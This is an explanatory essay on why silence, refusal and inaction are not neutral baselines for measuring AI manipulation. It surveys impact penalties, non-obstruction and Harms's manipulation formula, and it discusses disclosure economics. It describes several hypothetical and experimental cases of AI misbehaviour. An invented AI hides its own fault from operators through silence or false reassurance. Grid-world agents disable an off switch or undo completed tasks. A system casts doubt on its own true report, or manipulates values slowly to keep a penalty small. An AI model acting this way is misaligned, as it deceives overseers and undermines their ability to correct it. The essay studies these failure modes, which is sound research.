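# Why silence, refusal and default policies are not neutral baselines for judging AI influence

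## What a baseline does in a definition of manipulation

An AI system manipulates a person, roughly, when it steers what that person believes, wants or decides in a way that bypasses their judgement or works against their interests. Researchers agree on little beyond that, but many of their proposed definitions involve comparing what a person decides given the AI's actual behaviour with what the same person would have decided in some alternative situation, called the baseline. The baseline might be an AI that does nothing, sends no message, refuses to answer, or follows some standard set of rules. Any difference between the two decisions counts as the AI's influence, and the definer then has to say whether that influence was of a bad kind.

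Measuring an AI's influence against a baseline that itself influences people is like using a bathroom scale that shows three kilos when empty. Every reading is off by the same amount. Silence, refusal and default rules can't simply be assumed to have zero influence, even though the AI seems to be keeping out of the matter in each case. People react to silence and to refusals, and default rules steer them too.

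### Why anyone wants a baseline

The obvious alternative to using a baseline is to specify which decisions are good and define manipulation as leading people away from them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call it an "unenviable task" to write down which preferences a user ought to have. Their standard example is political beliefs. There may be no defensible ranking of them, building a ranking into a machine may be unethical, and designers may describe even a good ranking badly. Farquhar et al. call any part of the world "delicate" if it has this problem and deliberate action can easily damage it.

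They get around it by training the system on an altered score. They pick a default action, work out how the user's preferences would have developed under it, and score every other action as though the preferences had developed that way. Everything outside the delicate part still responds as it really would. A system that learns from this score gains nothing by shifting the preferences, because the shift doesn't affect the score, and nobody has to say which preferences are good. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the system may still shift preferences by accident, so their method is safe only where such accidents are unlikely to do harm.

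Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) state the same motive more bluntly in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*: "we don't know what good shifts are". They study recommenders, the software that picks which posts or videos a user sees. They name a few kinds of preference change that they more or less trust, such as the change that would happen without the recommender, and flag any system whose users' preferences drift far from those. They acknowledge that no list of trusted changes will be complete, so the method also penalises some harmless systems.

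*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user called Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob now wants the AI never to do this, but if he became a conspiracy theorist, he would want it to do this always. No behaviour satisfies both sets of preferences, and choosing between them is a value judgement. The same mathematics can also describe a case in which the influence looks welcome, which suggests that the formal description alone does not settle which preferences should count. A baseline at least replaces that question with the factual-sounding one of whether Bob's preferences developed differently from how they would have developed otherwise. The paper says that anyone who claims an AI influenced a person has to answer "relative to what?"

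### The general form

With the details of particular papers stripped away, the comparison looks like this:

influence = D( P(decision | actual policy), P(decision | baseline policy) )

A policy specifies what an AI does in every situation it can meet, including those in which it says nothing. P(decision | actual policy) gives the probability that a person chooses each available option if the AI follows its actual policy. P(decision | baseline policy) gives the corresponding probabilities for the same person, facing the same facts, if the AI follows the baseline policy instead. If the baseline is a world without the AI, that world replaces the baseline policy. Beliefs or values can replace decisions in the same formulas.

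Each person experiences only one of the two situations. The other has to be estimated from a model or from other people, which is why experimenters use control groups. For instance, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared people who had talked with a language model with people who had read static information cards.

D is whatever measure of difference the definer chooses. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues ask only whether the two distributions differ at all, so a policy either influences a person's preferences or does not. In the 2022 recommender paper, they measure the degree of difference. They take the items a user actually chose, measure how much the user values them under their current preferences, subtract how much the user would have valued them under the trusted preferences, and add up the results over time. A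 large positive total means that the user is enjoying things they would not have cared for if their preferences had been left undisturbed. For a choice between two options, D can simply be one probability minus the other, with the sign showing the direction of the push.

All of these measures give zero when a policy is compared with itself. Whatever the AI does under the baseline policy therefore counts as having no influence, however strongly people respond to it. The baseline can also become the behaviour that a system falls back on. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), an oversight proposal, assigns each situation a baseline action, which may be to do nothing, and penalises any other action by how far the overseers' evaluations of it differ from their evaluations of the baseline. If the designer gives the penalty enough weight, the system always takes the baseline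 action. When the baseline is to do nothing, that action has zero penalty even if it influences people, so a cautious designer who increases the weight makes the system choose it more often.

### Where the comparison sits

Not every definition of manipulation emphasizes this comparison. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reviewed the earlier literature and found that definitions draw on four factors: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to change people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. It has intent if it behaves as though it were planning to bring the change about, a definition that makes no claim about machine minds. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.

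The baseline is used to define harm. Carroll and colleagues discuss an account from Richens and colleagues in which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this account requires describing the world without the action. Carroll and colleagues quickly reject the easiest choice, the person's initial state, because people change without anyone manipulating them and many of the changes are good, such as the new beliefs a person gets from reading the news. Researchers therefore turn to "natural shifts", the changes a person would have gone through anyway.

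What would have happened "anyway" depends on what replaces the system. For a recommender, the 2023 review lists several possibilities: random recommendations, posts in reverse chronological order, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all. Users might end up with different politics under each. If users would have become more polarised without the system, a definition that uses that baseline treats the polarisation as normal and a system that reduces it as causing a deviation. The review concludes that these methods still contain value judgements, hidden in the design choices. The central problem is that people who define manipulation this way introduced the baseline to avoid saying which outcomes are good, but choosing a baseline raises the same question in a form that is easier to overlook.

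Leaving harm out of a definition of manipulation does not remove the need for a comparison. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) works with a definition based on whether a system acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human intentionally and covertly, and the word "change" is still comparative. So is the formal notion of an incentive that Farquhar and colleagues use, which depends on whether the system's reward would differ if some feature of the world were as it would have been under another action. An advantage of that test is that any other action will serve, so nobody has to single one out as neutral. But as the 2023 review points out, a system can have an incentive it never acts on, and a system that behaves at random could manipulate someone without having any incentive. Incentives explain why manipulation tends to arise but don't measure what happened to the person.

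Without the harm test, a definition also needs another way to tell good influence from bad. Some researchers call all intentional influence manipulative. Carroll and colleagues object, giving the example of a tutoring program that puts mathematics exercises in the best order for learning. Such a program has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless without that incentive.

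Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, avoid a baseline in a setting where a human decides whether to shut an AI down. They call the human "vigilant" if the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information available, letting the system continue would leave the human worse off in expectation than shutting it down. A system that ensures vigilance, and that the human can always shut down without loss, cannot escape shutdown by threats, deception or withholding information. Saying nothing is therefore treated as a possible means of influence. The definition needs no baseline policy because it does not depend on what the human would have decided had the AI behaved otherwise. It does need the human's utility, a numerical account of how good each outcome is for them, which people who use baselines hoped to avoid specifying. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) criticizes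 work in this line for assuming access to an explicit account of human utility, which limits its use in practice.

### An invented case

A fictitious example, with invented numbers, helps distinguish the candidate baselines. An AI system working for a company has a fault that its operators don't know about. The operators are its principals, the people whose instructions the system is meant to follow and who may correct it. They have to decide whether to take the system offline and correct it, and how likely they are to do so depends on what the system tells them about its condition.

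| What the operators face | Probability that they correct the system |
|---|---|
| No AI report exists, and they audit the system themselves | 0.60 |
| The AI is present and silent | 0.20 |
| The AI refuses to comment | 0.40 |
| The AI honestly reports the fault | 0.95 |
| The AI falsely reassures them | 0.05 |

In the first row, the AI is absent only as a source of reports. The faulty machine is still there to be corrected, but it has no way to comment on itself, and the operators know that.

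In the second row the channel exists, but the AI sends a null message, an empty output when it could have spoken. The two rows are easy to confuse because both fit the phrase "the AI does nothing". Theorists often use a single symbol for both, usually π0, the null policy, under which the AI never acts. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues use a policy that always takes a "no-operation" action to represent how a person's preferences would have developed in the absence of the system. For some systems, absence and a no-operation policy may be equivalent, but for the operators they are 0.40 apart.

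In a refusal (third row), the AI explicitly states that it will not answer. Unlike with silence, the operators learn that the system received a question and declined it. In abstention, which is similar, the AI states that it is withholding its judgement and leaves the decision to the operators.

The remaining kind of baseline is a reference policy, which is any policy, active or passive, that the definer chooses as the standard of comparison. If the definer chose honest reporting, for example, the fourth row would be the zero point.

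Compared with no AI report at all, an honest report has an influence of 0.95 − 0.60 = +0.35, which means the operators correct 95 out of 100 such faults instead of 60. This influence is large and nobody should object to it, so the word "influence" must not imply blame. Comparing the honest report with another row would give a different figure, and for some behaviours even the sign depends on the row.

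A neutral baseline would itself leave the decision where it already was, and that may not be 0.60. The operators arrive at 0.60 when left to themselves, but they do so through an audit that takes a certain number of people and hours, and they carry it out because they know that no report is coming. If a system that can report on itself is installed, they may audit less before it has said anything. The decision would then no longer stand at 0.60 when the AI speaks or stays silent. The operators' inclination on the day before the fault appeared can't serve as the baseline either, because there was not yet a decision about the fault.

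To check whether a baseline is neutral, we have to compare it with an earlier point, which is itself a baseline whose neutrality can be questioned. This regress ends only when someone picks a place to stop, but the choice need not be arbitrary. If the company is deciding whether to give the system a reporting channel, it should consider the world without one. If the channel has been running for a year and the question is whether the AI should have spoken this morning, a world without the channel was not a possible outcome this morning. Much of the formal work stops the regress by using an AI that does nothing as the baseline.

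## Comparing with an AI that does nothing

Researchers worked out the details of the no-action baseline while studying a different problem, the side effects of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a designer gives a system, called an agent, a numerical reward for what it achieves, and the agent learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward. A designer who wants an agent to carry a box across a room will reward the delivery but may forget to mention the vase in the way. Nobody can list everything an agent should leave intact, so an impact penalty instead lowers the agent's reward for changes it makes to the world in general.

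Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most of the proposals in one form:

R = R_spec − λ · d(state, baseline state)

R_spec is the reward the designer specified, d measures how far the actual state of the world is from a baseline state, and λ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the trade-off with a vase and an omelette. Walking around the vase takes the agent only a little longer, so even a modest penalty for breaking it makes the detour worthwhile. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, but the reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty. If we replace the state of the world with a person's decision, the penalty term is the influence formula from the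 previous section, weighted by λ.

### Three baselines on a conveyor belt

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. The agent is penalized according to how far the world is from that state. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a small grid world representing a sushi restaurant. A belt carries a dish one square along after each move the agent makes, and a hungry customer eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and the route that knocks the sushi off the belt is as long as the route that leaves it alone. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so once the customer has eaten, the world is far from its starting state, even though the agent didn't cause the change. With two of the three distance measures tested, the agent learned to knock the sushi off the belt, which kept the customer from eating it. With the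 third, the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did, so it had no effect. An agent with no penalty left the dish alone most of the time.

This behaviour is called interference, and it could also occur in the case of the operators and the faulty AI. Suppose the operators are inclined on Monday to leave the system running, then audit it and find the fault. A penalty on how far they move from Monday's inclination gives the system an incentive to obstruct the audit. Carroll and colleagues rejected a person's initial state as a baseline because people often change for good reasons. Worse, the sushi experiment suggests that a system trained against such a baseline may actively prevent those changes.

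The inaction baseline is instead the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten anyway, so the agent incurs no penalty for the meal, and in the experiment it no longer interfered. A different grid exposed a new problem. In this one, the belt carries a vase towards the end, where it will break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase deviates from the baseline and the agent incurs a penalty at every step. Under several of the distance measures, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back on.

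Lindner and colleagues attribute this "offsetting" to designers rewarding the event that marks the task as done (the vase leaving the belt) but not the consequence that made the task worth doing. The same thing could happen with a fault report. Suppose the company rewards the system for filing an honest report, but penalises it for any difference between the operators' decision and the one they would have made had it stayed silent throughout. The report raises the probability of a correction from 0.20 to 0.95, and the system is penalised for the gap of 0.75 for as long as the operators intend to correct it. Once it has received the reward for filing, it can reduce the penalty by casting doubt on its own report. If that lowered the probability to 0.30, the gap would shrink to 0.10.

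Some offsetting is desirable, though. Lindner and colleagues borrow an example from later work by Krakovna's group, in which an agent opens the front door to go to the shops, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Closing the door undoes a by-product of the task, whereas putting the first vase back on the belt undoes the point of the task. Similarly, if the operators' system runs a diagnostic test that sets off a warning light, it should tell them that the light was only a test, but it should not retract a true report. Both statements bring the operators' decision back towards the baseline, so a penalty based only on distance does not distinguish between them.

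The stepwise inaction baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues adapt from work by Alexander Turner's group, is updated at every step. It is the state the world would be in now if the agent had acted as it did until one step ago and then done nothing. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward. The next baseline already includes the rescued vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. In the experiment, no version of the penalty with this baseline produced offsetting.

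Comparing each action with one step of inaction misses delayed effects. When an agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the moment of comparison. By the time it breaks, one step of inaction would not have saved it, so the baseline contains a broken vase too. Human decisions leave far more room for such delays. The faulty system might remark in March that the company's auditors tend to exaggerate. In June the auditors find the fault, and the operators ignore them because of that remark. Since the system does nothing in June, it matches the baseline and its measured influence is zero.

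Krakovna and colleagues fix this by simulating two futures, called rollouts. One starts from the world with the action in it and the other from the world without it. The agent does nothing further in either, and the action is penalized for any difference that emerges. The researchers could compute the results of inaction because they had a perfect model of their grids. Nobody has such a model of the operators, and a rollout from the March remark would have to predict how they would respond to an auditor's findings three months later.

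Lindner and colleagues point out a problem that would remain even with a perfect model. The simulated agent takes one action and then freezes, so the simulation leaves out any later steps it would take to complete or correct that action. A system that explains a fault in two messages would be penalized for the alarm that the first would cause if the second never came. The shopping agent is likewise penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, which removes its reason to close it.

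### When doing nothing causes the crash

All of this assumes that doing nothing is harmless, but in a car on a motorway it isn't. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where inaction at any moment leads to a crash. The agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues add that comparing with inaction from the start doesn't help if the AI took over from a human driver when the car was already moving at speed. Following the road would be a better baseline, but that is an active policy that somebody has to design, and no general method for designing one exists.

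Once people rely on a system's reports, informing them somewhat resembles steering them, because the reports change what they do. In the invented case, operators who hear nothing correct only 20 out of 100 faults. Suppose silence is the baseline and the penalty is d, the size of the change in the probability of correction in either direction. An honest report raises that probability from 0.20 to 0.95, for a penalty of 0.75, while a false reassurance lowers it from 0.20 to 0.05, for a penalty of 0.15. The system is penalized five times as much for telling the truth as for lying, because most faults already go uncorrected when it stays silent.

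One might hope to fix this by charging only for losses. The main distance measure in Krakovna and colleagues, relative reachability, works this way:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

R(x; s) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from x to s. The measure adds up the options that the agent has closed off and ignores those it has opened up. Breaking a hundred vases therefore carries a larger penalty than breaking one, a difference that a simple test of whether the baseline state is still reachable would miss.

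However, in one experiment, penalizing only lost options led the agent to disable an off switch that would otherwise have ended the run before it reached its goal. This happened with relative reachability under the inaction baseline, and the agent left the switch alone when the measure penalized any change. The results were the same with a related measure that tracks how well the agent could pursue various goals. A likely explanation is that an agent that does nothing gets switched off, so disabling the switch only adds options, which this version does not penalize. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing every change also discourages the changes people want.

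The size of a change doesn't reliably show whether it is bad, as Lindner and colleagues illustrate with a chemical plant. An AI runs the plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases, compared with a plant that isn't operating. It will therefore prefer releasing a small amount of poison to releasing a larger amount of oxygen. Adjusting the weight of the penalty, λ, doesn't help, because the AI will shut the plant down if λ is high and may still release poison if λ is low. The designer has to specify which effects are bad, but the baseline was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary for effects on human decisions.

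Lindner and colleagues also worry about settings in which small actions have large and unpredictable effects. Every ordinary action then takes the world far from the baseline, so the agent does best by not acting. If a designer lowers λ step by step until the agent acts, it may go straight from idle to dangerous. Conversation is plausibly such a setting, since almost anything an AI says changes something about what a person does next. One remedy, which they credit to Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, is to compare the probabilities of outcomes under each policy rather than one actual history with one hypothetical history. The influence formula already does this, which averages out accidents unrelated to the AI, but somebody still has to choose the policy to compare against.

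### Never deployed, or deployed and idle

"Doing nothing" can mean that the AI was never switched on, which is how Armstrong and Levinstein define it. Krakovna and colleagues instead use a running agent that always takes a "no-op" action, and assume each no-op has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. In a footnote, Lindner and colleagues note that these definitions differ slightly, because "the mere presence of the agent can influence the environment".

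The difference between an idle AI and one that was never deployed rarely matters on a grid, where the belt runs at the same speed whether or not an idle robot is standing beside it. But people adjust to what they believe a machine will do for them, as the operators do when they audit less. The silent system therefore has an influence of 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40 if the baseline is an AI that was never deployed, and zero if the baseline is an idle AI.

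Both versions are hard to define over a long period. The figure of 0.60 depends on assuming that a company without this AI would not have bought a competitor's system or hired more auditors instead. If the AI is present but idle, operators who notice that an expensive system has produced nothing for a month will have it repaired or replaced, so a baseline of permanent idleness tends to become a baseline with some other AI in it.

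### Comparing what people can achieve with the AI on and off

Turner has also proposed a test called non-obstruction, which uses a switched-off AI as its baseline but compares something other than decisions. An AI is non-obstructive, with respect to a chosen set of goals, if for every goal P in the set

V_P(AI on) ≥ V_P(AI off)

V_P is the payoff a person with goal P can expect when they pursue it as well as they actually know how. Switching the AI on must not lower V_P for any goal P in the set.

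Turner illustrates this with a small game. A person who leaves the AI off can choose between doughnuts and dogs. If they switch it on, the AI alone decides, and it can also deliver pancakes, which the person can't get unaided. An AI that always delivers pancakes suits people who like pancakes best but obstructs those who would rather have a dog. No fixed choice by the AI suits everyone, because the result no longer depends on what the person wants. Turner applies the same idea to manipulation. If a shopper asks an AI for help and would end up with blue shoes no matter what they liked at first, the AI has probably manipulated them.

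This test handles the operators' case better than an impact penalty does. If they want faults corrected, an honest report leaves them better off than they would be with the AI off (0.95 against 0.60), so the test allows the report, however large its influence. Silence leaves them worse off (0.20 against 0.60), so the test counts it as obstruction, which a comparison with an idle AI could never do.

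The test still depends on how good the world is with the AI off. If a second, hostile AI is about to ruin everything, every goal has a very low payoff with the first AI off, so the first AI passes even if it ruins everything itself. Turner acknowledges this and replies that the test describes an AI's actual effects rather than its intentions. The test also treats the person's goal as a fixed payoff function, which he concedes is unrealistic. Someone who gives up a goal after hearing a good argument will probably do badly by the standard of the old goal, and so will someone who has been brainwashed out of it.

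### Harms's measure of manipulation

In 2024 the researcher Max Harms proposed a formula as part of an attempt to define corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's property of helping its principals notice and fix its flaws. The formula combines a measure of the principal's power with a measure of how far the AI has changed the principal's values.

Harms defines power as the degree to which outcomes depend on what a person does. His example is Queen Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her careless servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time, so her dinner has an expected value of 44.5. If she instead ordered according to randomly drawn tastes, each dish would be equally likely, and dinner would be worth 13.3 on average by her real tastes.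 Her power is the difference between these two values, about 31.

With perfectly obedient servants, her power rises to about 57. If the servants ignore her orders and read her favourite dish from her body language, she gets pizza every night, but her power drops to zero because what she orders no longer makes any difference.

Empowerment is then the power a principal can expect under the AI's policy π, minus the power they could expect under the null policy π0. In averaging over the values a person might have, Harms uses a weighting fixed in advance that favours simple values. If he used the values people are actually likely to hold, an AI could raise its score by making those values more random. The fixed weighting has a drawback, which is that an AI could raise a principal's power by giving them entirely different values and pay nothing for having done so. Harms therefore adds a second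 term:

manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))) / sim(P(V|π), P(V|π0)) − 1

P(V|π) is the probability distribution over the principal's values if the AI follows π, and P(V|π0) is the distribution if it follows the null policy. The function sim is 1 when the distributions are identical and approaches 0 as their overlap disappears. The top of the fraction exceeds 1 only if the AI reduces the principal's power. An AI that changes neither the principal's power nor values scores 1/1 − 1 = 0.

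Harms suggests sim = exp(−KL) as one possibility. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one distribution P departs from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) ln(P(v) / Q(v))

Suppose a principal is torn between putting loyalty first and putting honesty first, and under π0 would be equally likely to end up either way. Under the AI's policy the chances become 80% and 20%. Then KL = 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.19, sim ≈ 0.82, and the manipulation score is 1/0.82 − 1 ≈ 0.21, provided the principal hasn't lost power. It makes no difference whether the AI got there by teaching philosophy or by brainwashing. A few other invented cases are helpful for comparison:

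| What the AI does | Values under π0 | Values under π | Empowerment | sim | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches philosophy | 50/50 | 80/20 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Brainwashes the principal | 50/50 | 80/20 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Blocks an outsider's propaganda | 80/20 | 50/50 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Lets the propaganda through | 80/20 | 80/20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Takes power from the principal, leaves values alone | 50/50 | 50/50 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |

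In the propaganda rows, an outsider would have shifted the principal to 80/20 if the AI had done nothing. KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so protecting the principal scores slightly worse here than brainwashing them to the same extent.

### What goes wrong with the formula

Harms himself points out that the measure discourages an AI from helping people change their values in ways they would endorse on reflection, even by something as harmless as talking about the history of philosophy. This matters because the score the AI is supposed to maximise is empowerment multiplied by the same similarity term, sim, so the AI has a reason to avoid whatever lowers sim.

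Defending the principal against third parties lowers it too. The principal's values under π0 reflect whatever propagandists and advertisers would have done to them, so an AI that keeps these people away moves its principal off the baseline, even if the principal asked for protection. When a reader raised this objection, Harms agreed and added that the AI couldn't even let its principal use a general tool it had provided, such as a fortress, to keep manipulators out. In the extreme case, the AI might have to manipulate the principal itself, on behalf of the outsiders it had displaced.

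The formula also gives the AI a reason to undo what people have learned. After a few months of ordinary help, the principal will have picked up some new views, and making the principal forget them would bring sim back towards 1. The agent in the vase example puts the vase back on the belt for the same reason.

The baseline fails in a strange way if it reflects what would really happen under π0. The principal would presumably switch off an AI that never did anything and build another that worked, and the replacement might change the principal's values considerably over the years. P(V|π0) would then describe the values of someone shaped by the replacement, and the original AI would score best by shaping them in the same way, even if that meant brainwashing them. Harms notes that this pressure reinforces itself, because expecting other AIs to behave this way makes the baseline even worse.

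His reply is to compare with an AI that does nothing for only a moment. In his thought experiment, the AI contains a quantum coin that has a 1 in 10^30 chance each minute of making it freeze for that minute. The baseline is what the principal's values would be if the coin had just made the AI freeze. A minute is too short for anyone to build a replacement AI or for a propagandist to have much effect, so the baseline is roughly the principal's current values. The AI may therefore build the fortress when asked, even if the principal's values end up, years later, far from where permanent inaction would have left them.

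This deals with the replacement AI and with most of the trouble over third parties, but it is the stepwise baseline again, so it also undercounts slow effects. KL grows roughly with the square of a small change, so many small changes add up to a much lower score than one big change. Suppose an AI moves the principal from 50/50 to 80/20 one percentage point at a time, in thirty separate minutes, and each minute's baseline starts where the last one ended. The thirty scores add up to about 0.007, while doing it all at once scores 0.21, so an AI that manipulated the principal slowly would receive about a thirtieth of the penalty. Harms suggests spreading the comparison over a somewhat longer window, but doesn't specify how long.

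He calls the formula wrong and incomplete. He adopted its crude comparison of values because it works in toy problems, and advised against making such measures central to any training process. He later added a warning that the whole formalism is critically flawed. He would rather train an AI on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour, beginning with familiar tasks for which people agree on what manipulation looks like, and train it to be passive everywhere else. This makes inaction the cautious fallback again, but it could harm the operators, because a passive AI would leave them to find a fault of an unanticipated kind by themselves.

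### Changing plans and changing values

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that Harms understates how bad the comparison is. Even plainly true information can change what a person wants, so if the AI is penalized for every such change, it can hardly tell its principals anything. He raises the same objection to using impact penalties against manipulation. Changing a person's goals has unusually large later effects, so a penalty on large effects could apply to good advice as well as manipulation, since both change goals.

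Harms replied in the comments that V stands for terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. An AI that follows his rule may tell its principal that the shop is closed, which changes the principal's plan to go there. But it should not change how much the principal cares about pigs by telling intense stories about their suffering. As an example, he described learning on his drive home that an accident had closed the road through a town. He took a detour, so the news changed his plan but not how he judged outcomes. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated the point and added a note to the essay. He still thought the distinction too abstract to be useful for the brain-like AI he works on, because he has no good idea how to build such a motivation into it.

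Harms's answer seems right for the fault report. The operators wanted a working system before they read the report and still want one afterwards, so the report changes only what they do about it. The case of the pigs is harder. A person who cares more about pigs after hearing true accounts of their lives may have acquired a new value, or may have learned that their existing dislike of suffering applies to pigs. The AI's manipulation score is positive under the first description and zero under the second, and the formula doesn't determine which description to use. Byrnes suspects that no principled boundary exists, because human goals are under-determined and always have causes outside the person. Harms himself worries about an AI that warps his values by telling him a series of facts.

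Harms made an exception to his answer: the AI may tell the pig stories if it needs them to counteract some other pressure and keep the principal closer to the values they would have had under the null policy. So whether a story is forbidden or called for in a given household depends on what would have happened there if the AI had done nothing.

The distinction between plans and values also fails to expose an AI that conceals its fault by keeping quiet. Its silence moves the operators from 0.60 to 0.20 without changing their values, so sim stays at 1. They may well have lost power over whether the system gets fixed, but the formula measures that loss relative to π0. If π0 is an AI that is present and silent, the baseline already includes the loss and the manipulation score is zero.

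## How silence changes what people believe and do

When the AI is silent, the operators correct 20 faults in 100 instead of 60. Silence can change a decision like theirs in three ways. People may infer something from it. It may allow an outcome that happens unless somebody acts. And people who expected to hear from the AI may have skipped checks they would otherwise have made. If an AI never speaks about anything, people have no good reason to infer anything from its silence, but defaults and skipped checks can still change what they do.

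### What people infer from a missing message

Suppose the operators put the probability of a fault at 0.2. They also think that the system knows its own condition with probability 0.8, whether or not it is faulty. It never lies, and it says nothing when it doesn't know. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a fault once they have heard nothing:

P(fault | silence) = P(silence | fault) × P(fault) / [P(silence | fault) × P(fault) + P(silence | no fault) × P(no fault)]

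An AI that speaks only to give good news is always silent when there is a fault. When there is no fault, it is silent only if it doesn't know that, which has probability 0.2. Its silence therefore raises the probability of a fault from 0.2 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.56. An AI that speaks only to report faults is silent about a fault only when it doesn't know of it, and is always silent when there is no fault, so its silence lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.8) ≈ 0.048.

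The number that matters here is the likelihood ratio of silence, which is P(silence | fault) divided by P(silence | no fault). It is 1/0.2 = 5 for the AI that gives only good news and 0.2/1 = 0.2 for the one that reports only faults. Multiplying the odds of a fault before the silence (0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25) by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. The ratio becomes more extreme as the AI gets better at knowing its own condition:

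| Probability that the AI knows its condition | P(fault) after silence, if it gives only good news | P(fault) after silence, if it reports only faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.048 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.0025 |

Silence is uninformative only if it is equally likely with and without a fault, so that the ratio is exactly 1. An AI that never speaks meets this condition, and so does one that speaks at random. A candid AI that reports whatever it knows, good or bad, also meets it, because its silence shows only that it doesn't know, but this holds only if a fault doesn't affect its ability to diagnose itself. If the AI knows its condition 80% of the time without a fault but only half the time with one, the ratio becomes 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and silence raises the probability of a fault to 0.38.

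People interpret an AI's silence by the rule they believe it follows, which may not be its real one. After the same silence, an operator who expects the system to report faults, like a smoke alarm, puts the probability of a fault at 0.048, while one who expects it to report only good news, like a salesman, puts it at 0.56. A third who finds both descriptions equally plausible stays at 0.2, because the two possibilities happen to cancel out. An AI that is always silent can therefore mislead people badly if they don't know that it is always silent. Its silence is equally likely with or without a fault, so the true ratio is 1, but operators who expect an alarm will take the silence as good news.

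### Why concealment can pay

Economists first worked through this problem for sellers. In separate papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom asked what happens when sellers can prove how good their product is but may also keep quiet. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5, each level is equally common, and buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay the average, 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would get more by proving their quality, so they do. The average among the silent is now 2, which gives the seller with a 3 a reason to speak, and then the seller with a 2. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only sellers of the worst product are silent and buyers treat silence as proof of the lowest quality.

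This process depends on buyers being sure that the seller knows the product's quality. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it stops early if some sellers may have nothing to disclose. In the same example, suppose half of all sellers don't know their product's quality. Buyers can't tell these sellers from those with something to hide, so they pay about 2.6 for any silent seller's product. Sellers with a product of quality 1 or 2 therefore gain by staying silent.

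The operators' system matches Dye's case when it reports only good news. If it always had information about its own condition, silence would prove a fault. Because it lacks that information a fifth of the time, the operators put the probability of a fault at 0.56 after silence, and they can't tell whether the system is concealing a fault or has no information to report.

Laboratory evidence suggests that real people do not even get as far as 0.56. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) used a simple game in which a sender chooses whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then acts. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were correct on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what they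 hadn't been told, at least without repeated feedback.

Our operators will probably get little feedback. They may learn months later, or never, that a quiet week hid a fault. An operator who infers nothing from the silence of an AI that reports only good news keeps their estimate of the risk at 0.2. Comparing the operator's beliefs before and after the silence would then show no influence. But the evidence supports 0.56, so the operator is badly underestimating the danger, and the concealment has worked because the estimate did not change.

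### Headlines and pictures without labels

Warning labels usually produce the opposite error, since most labels carry bad news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied what happens to false headlines that fact-checkers haven't yet checked. They start from the same Bayesian reasoning. If a reader thinks that fact-checkers check some headlines and do so better than chance, a missing warning should make a headline more believable, because it might have passed a check.

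In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. A control group saw no warnings. For everyone else, half of the false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had begun using after the 2016 election. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. Average ratings of untagged headlines rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These increases are tiny, but about a third of the size of the warning's own effect. The researchers asked some participants about the untagged headlines, and 21.5% thought someone had checked and verified them.

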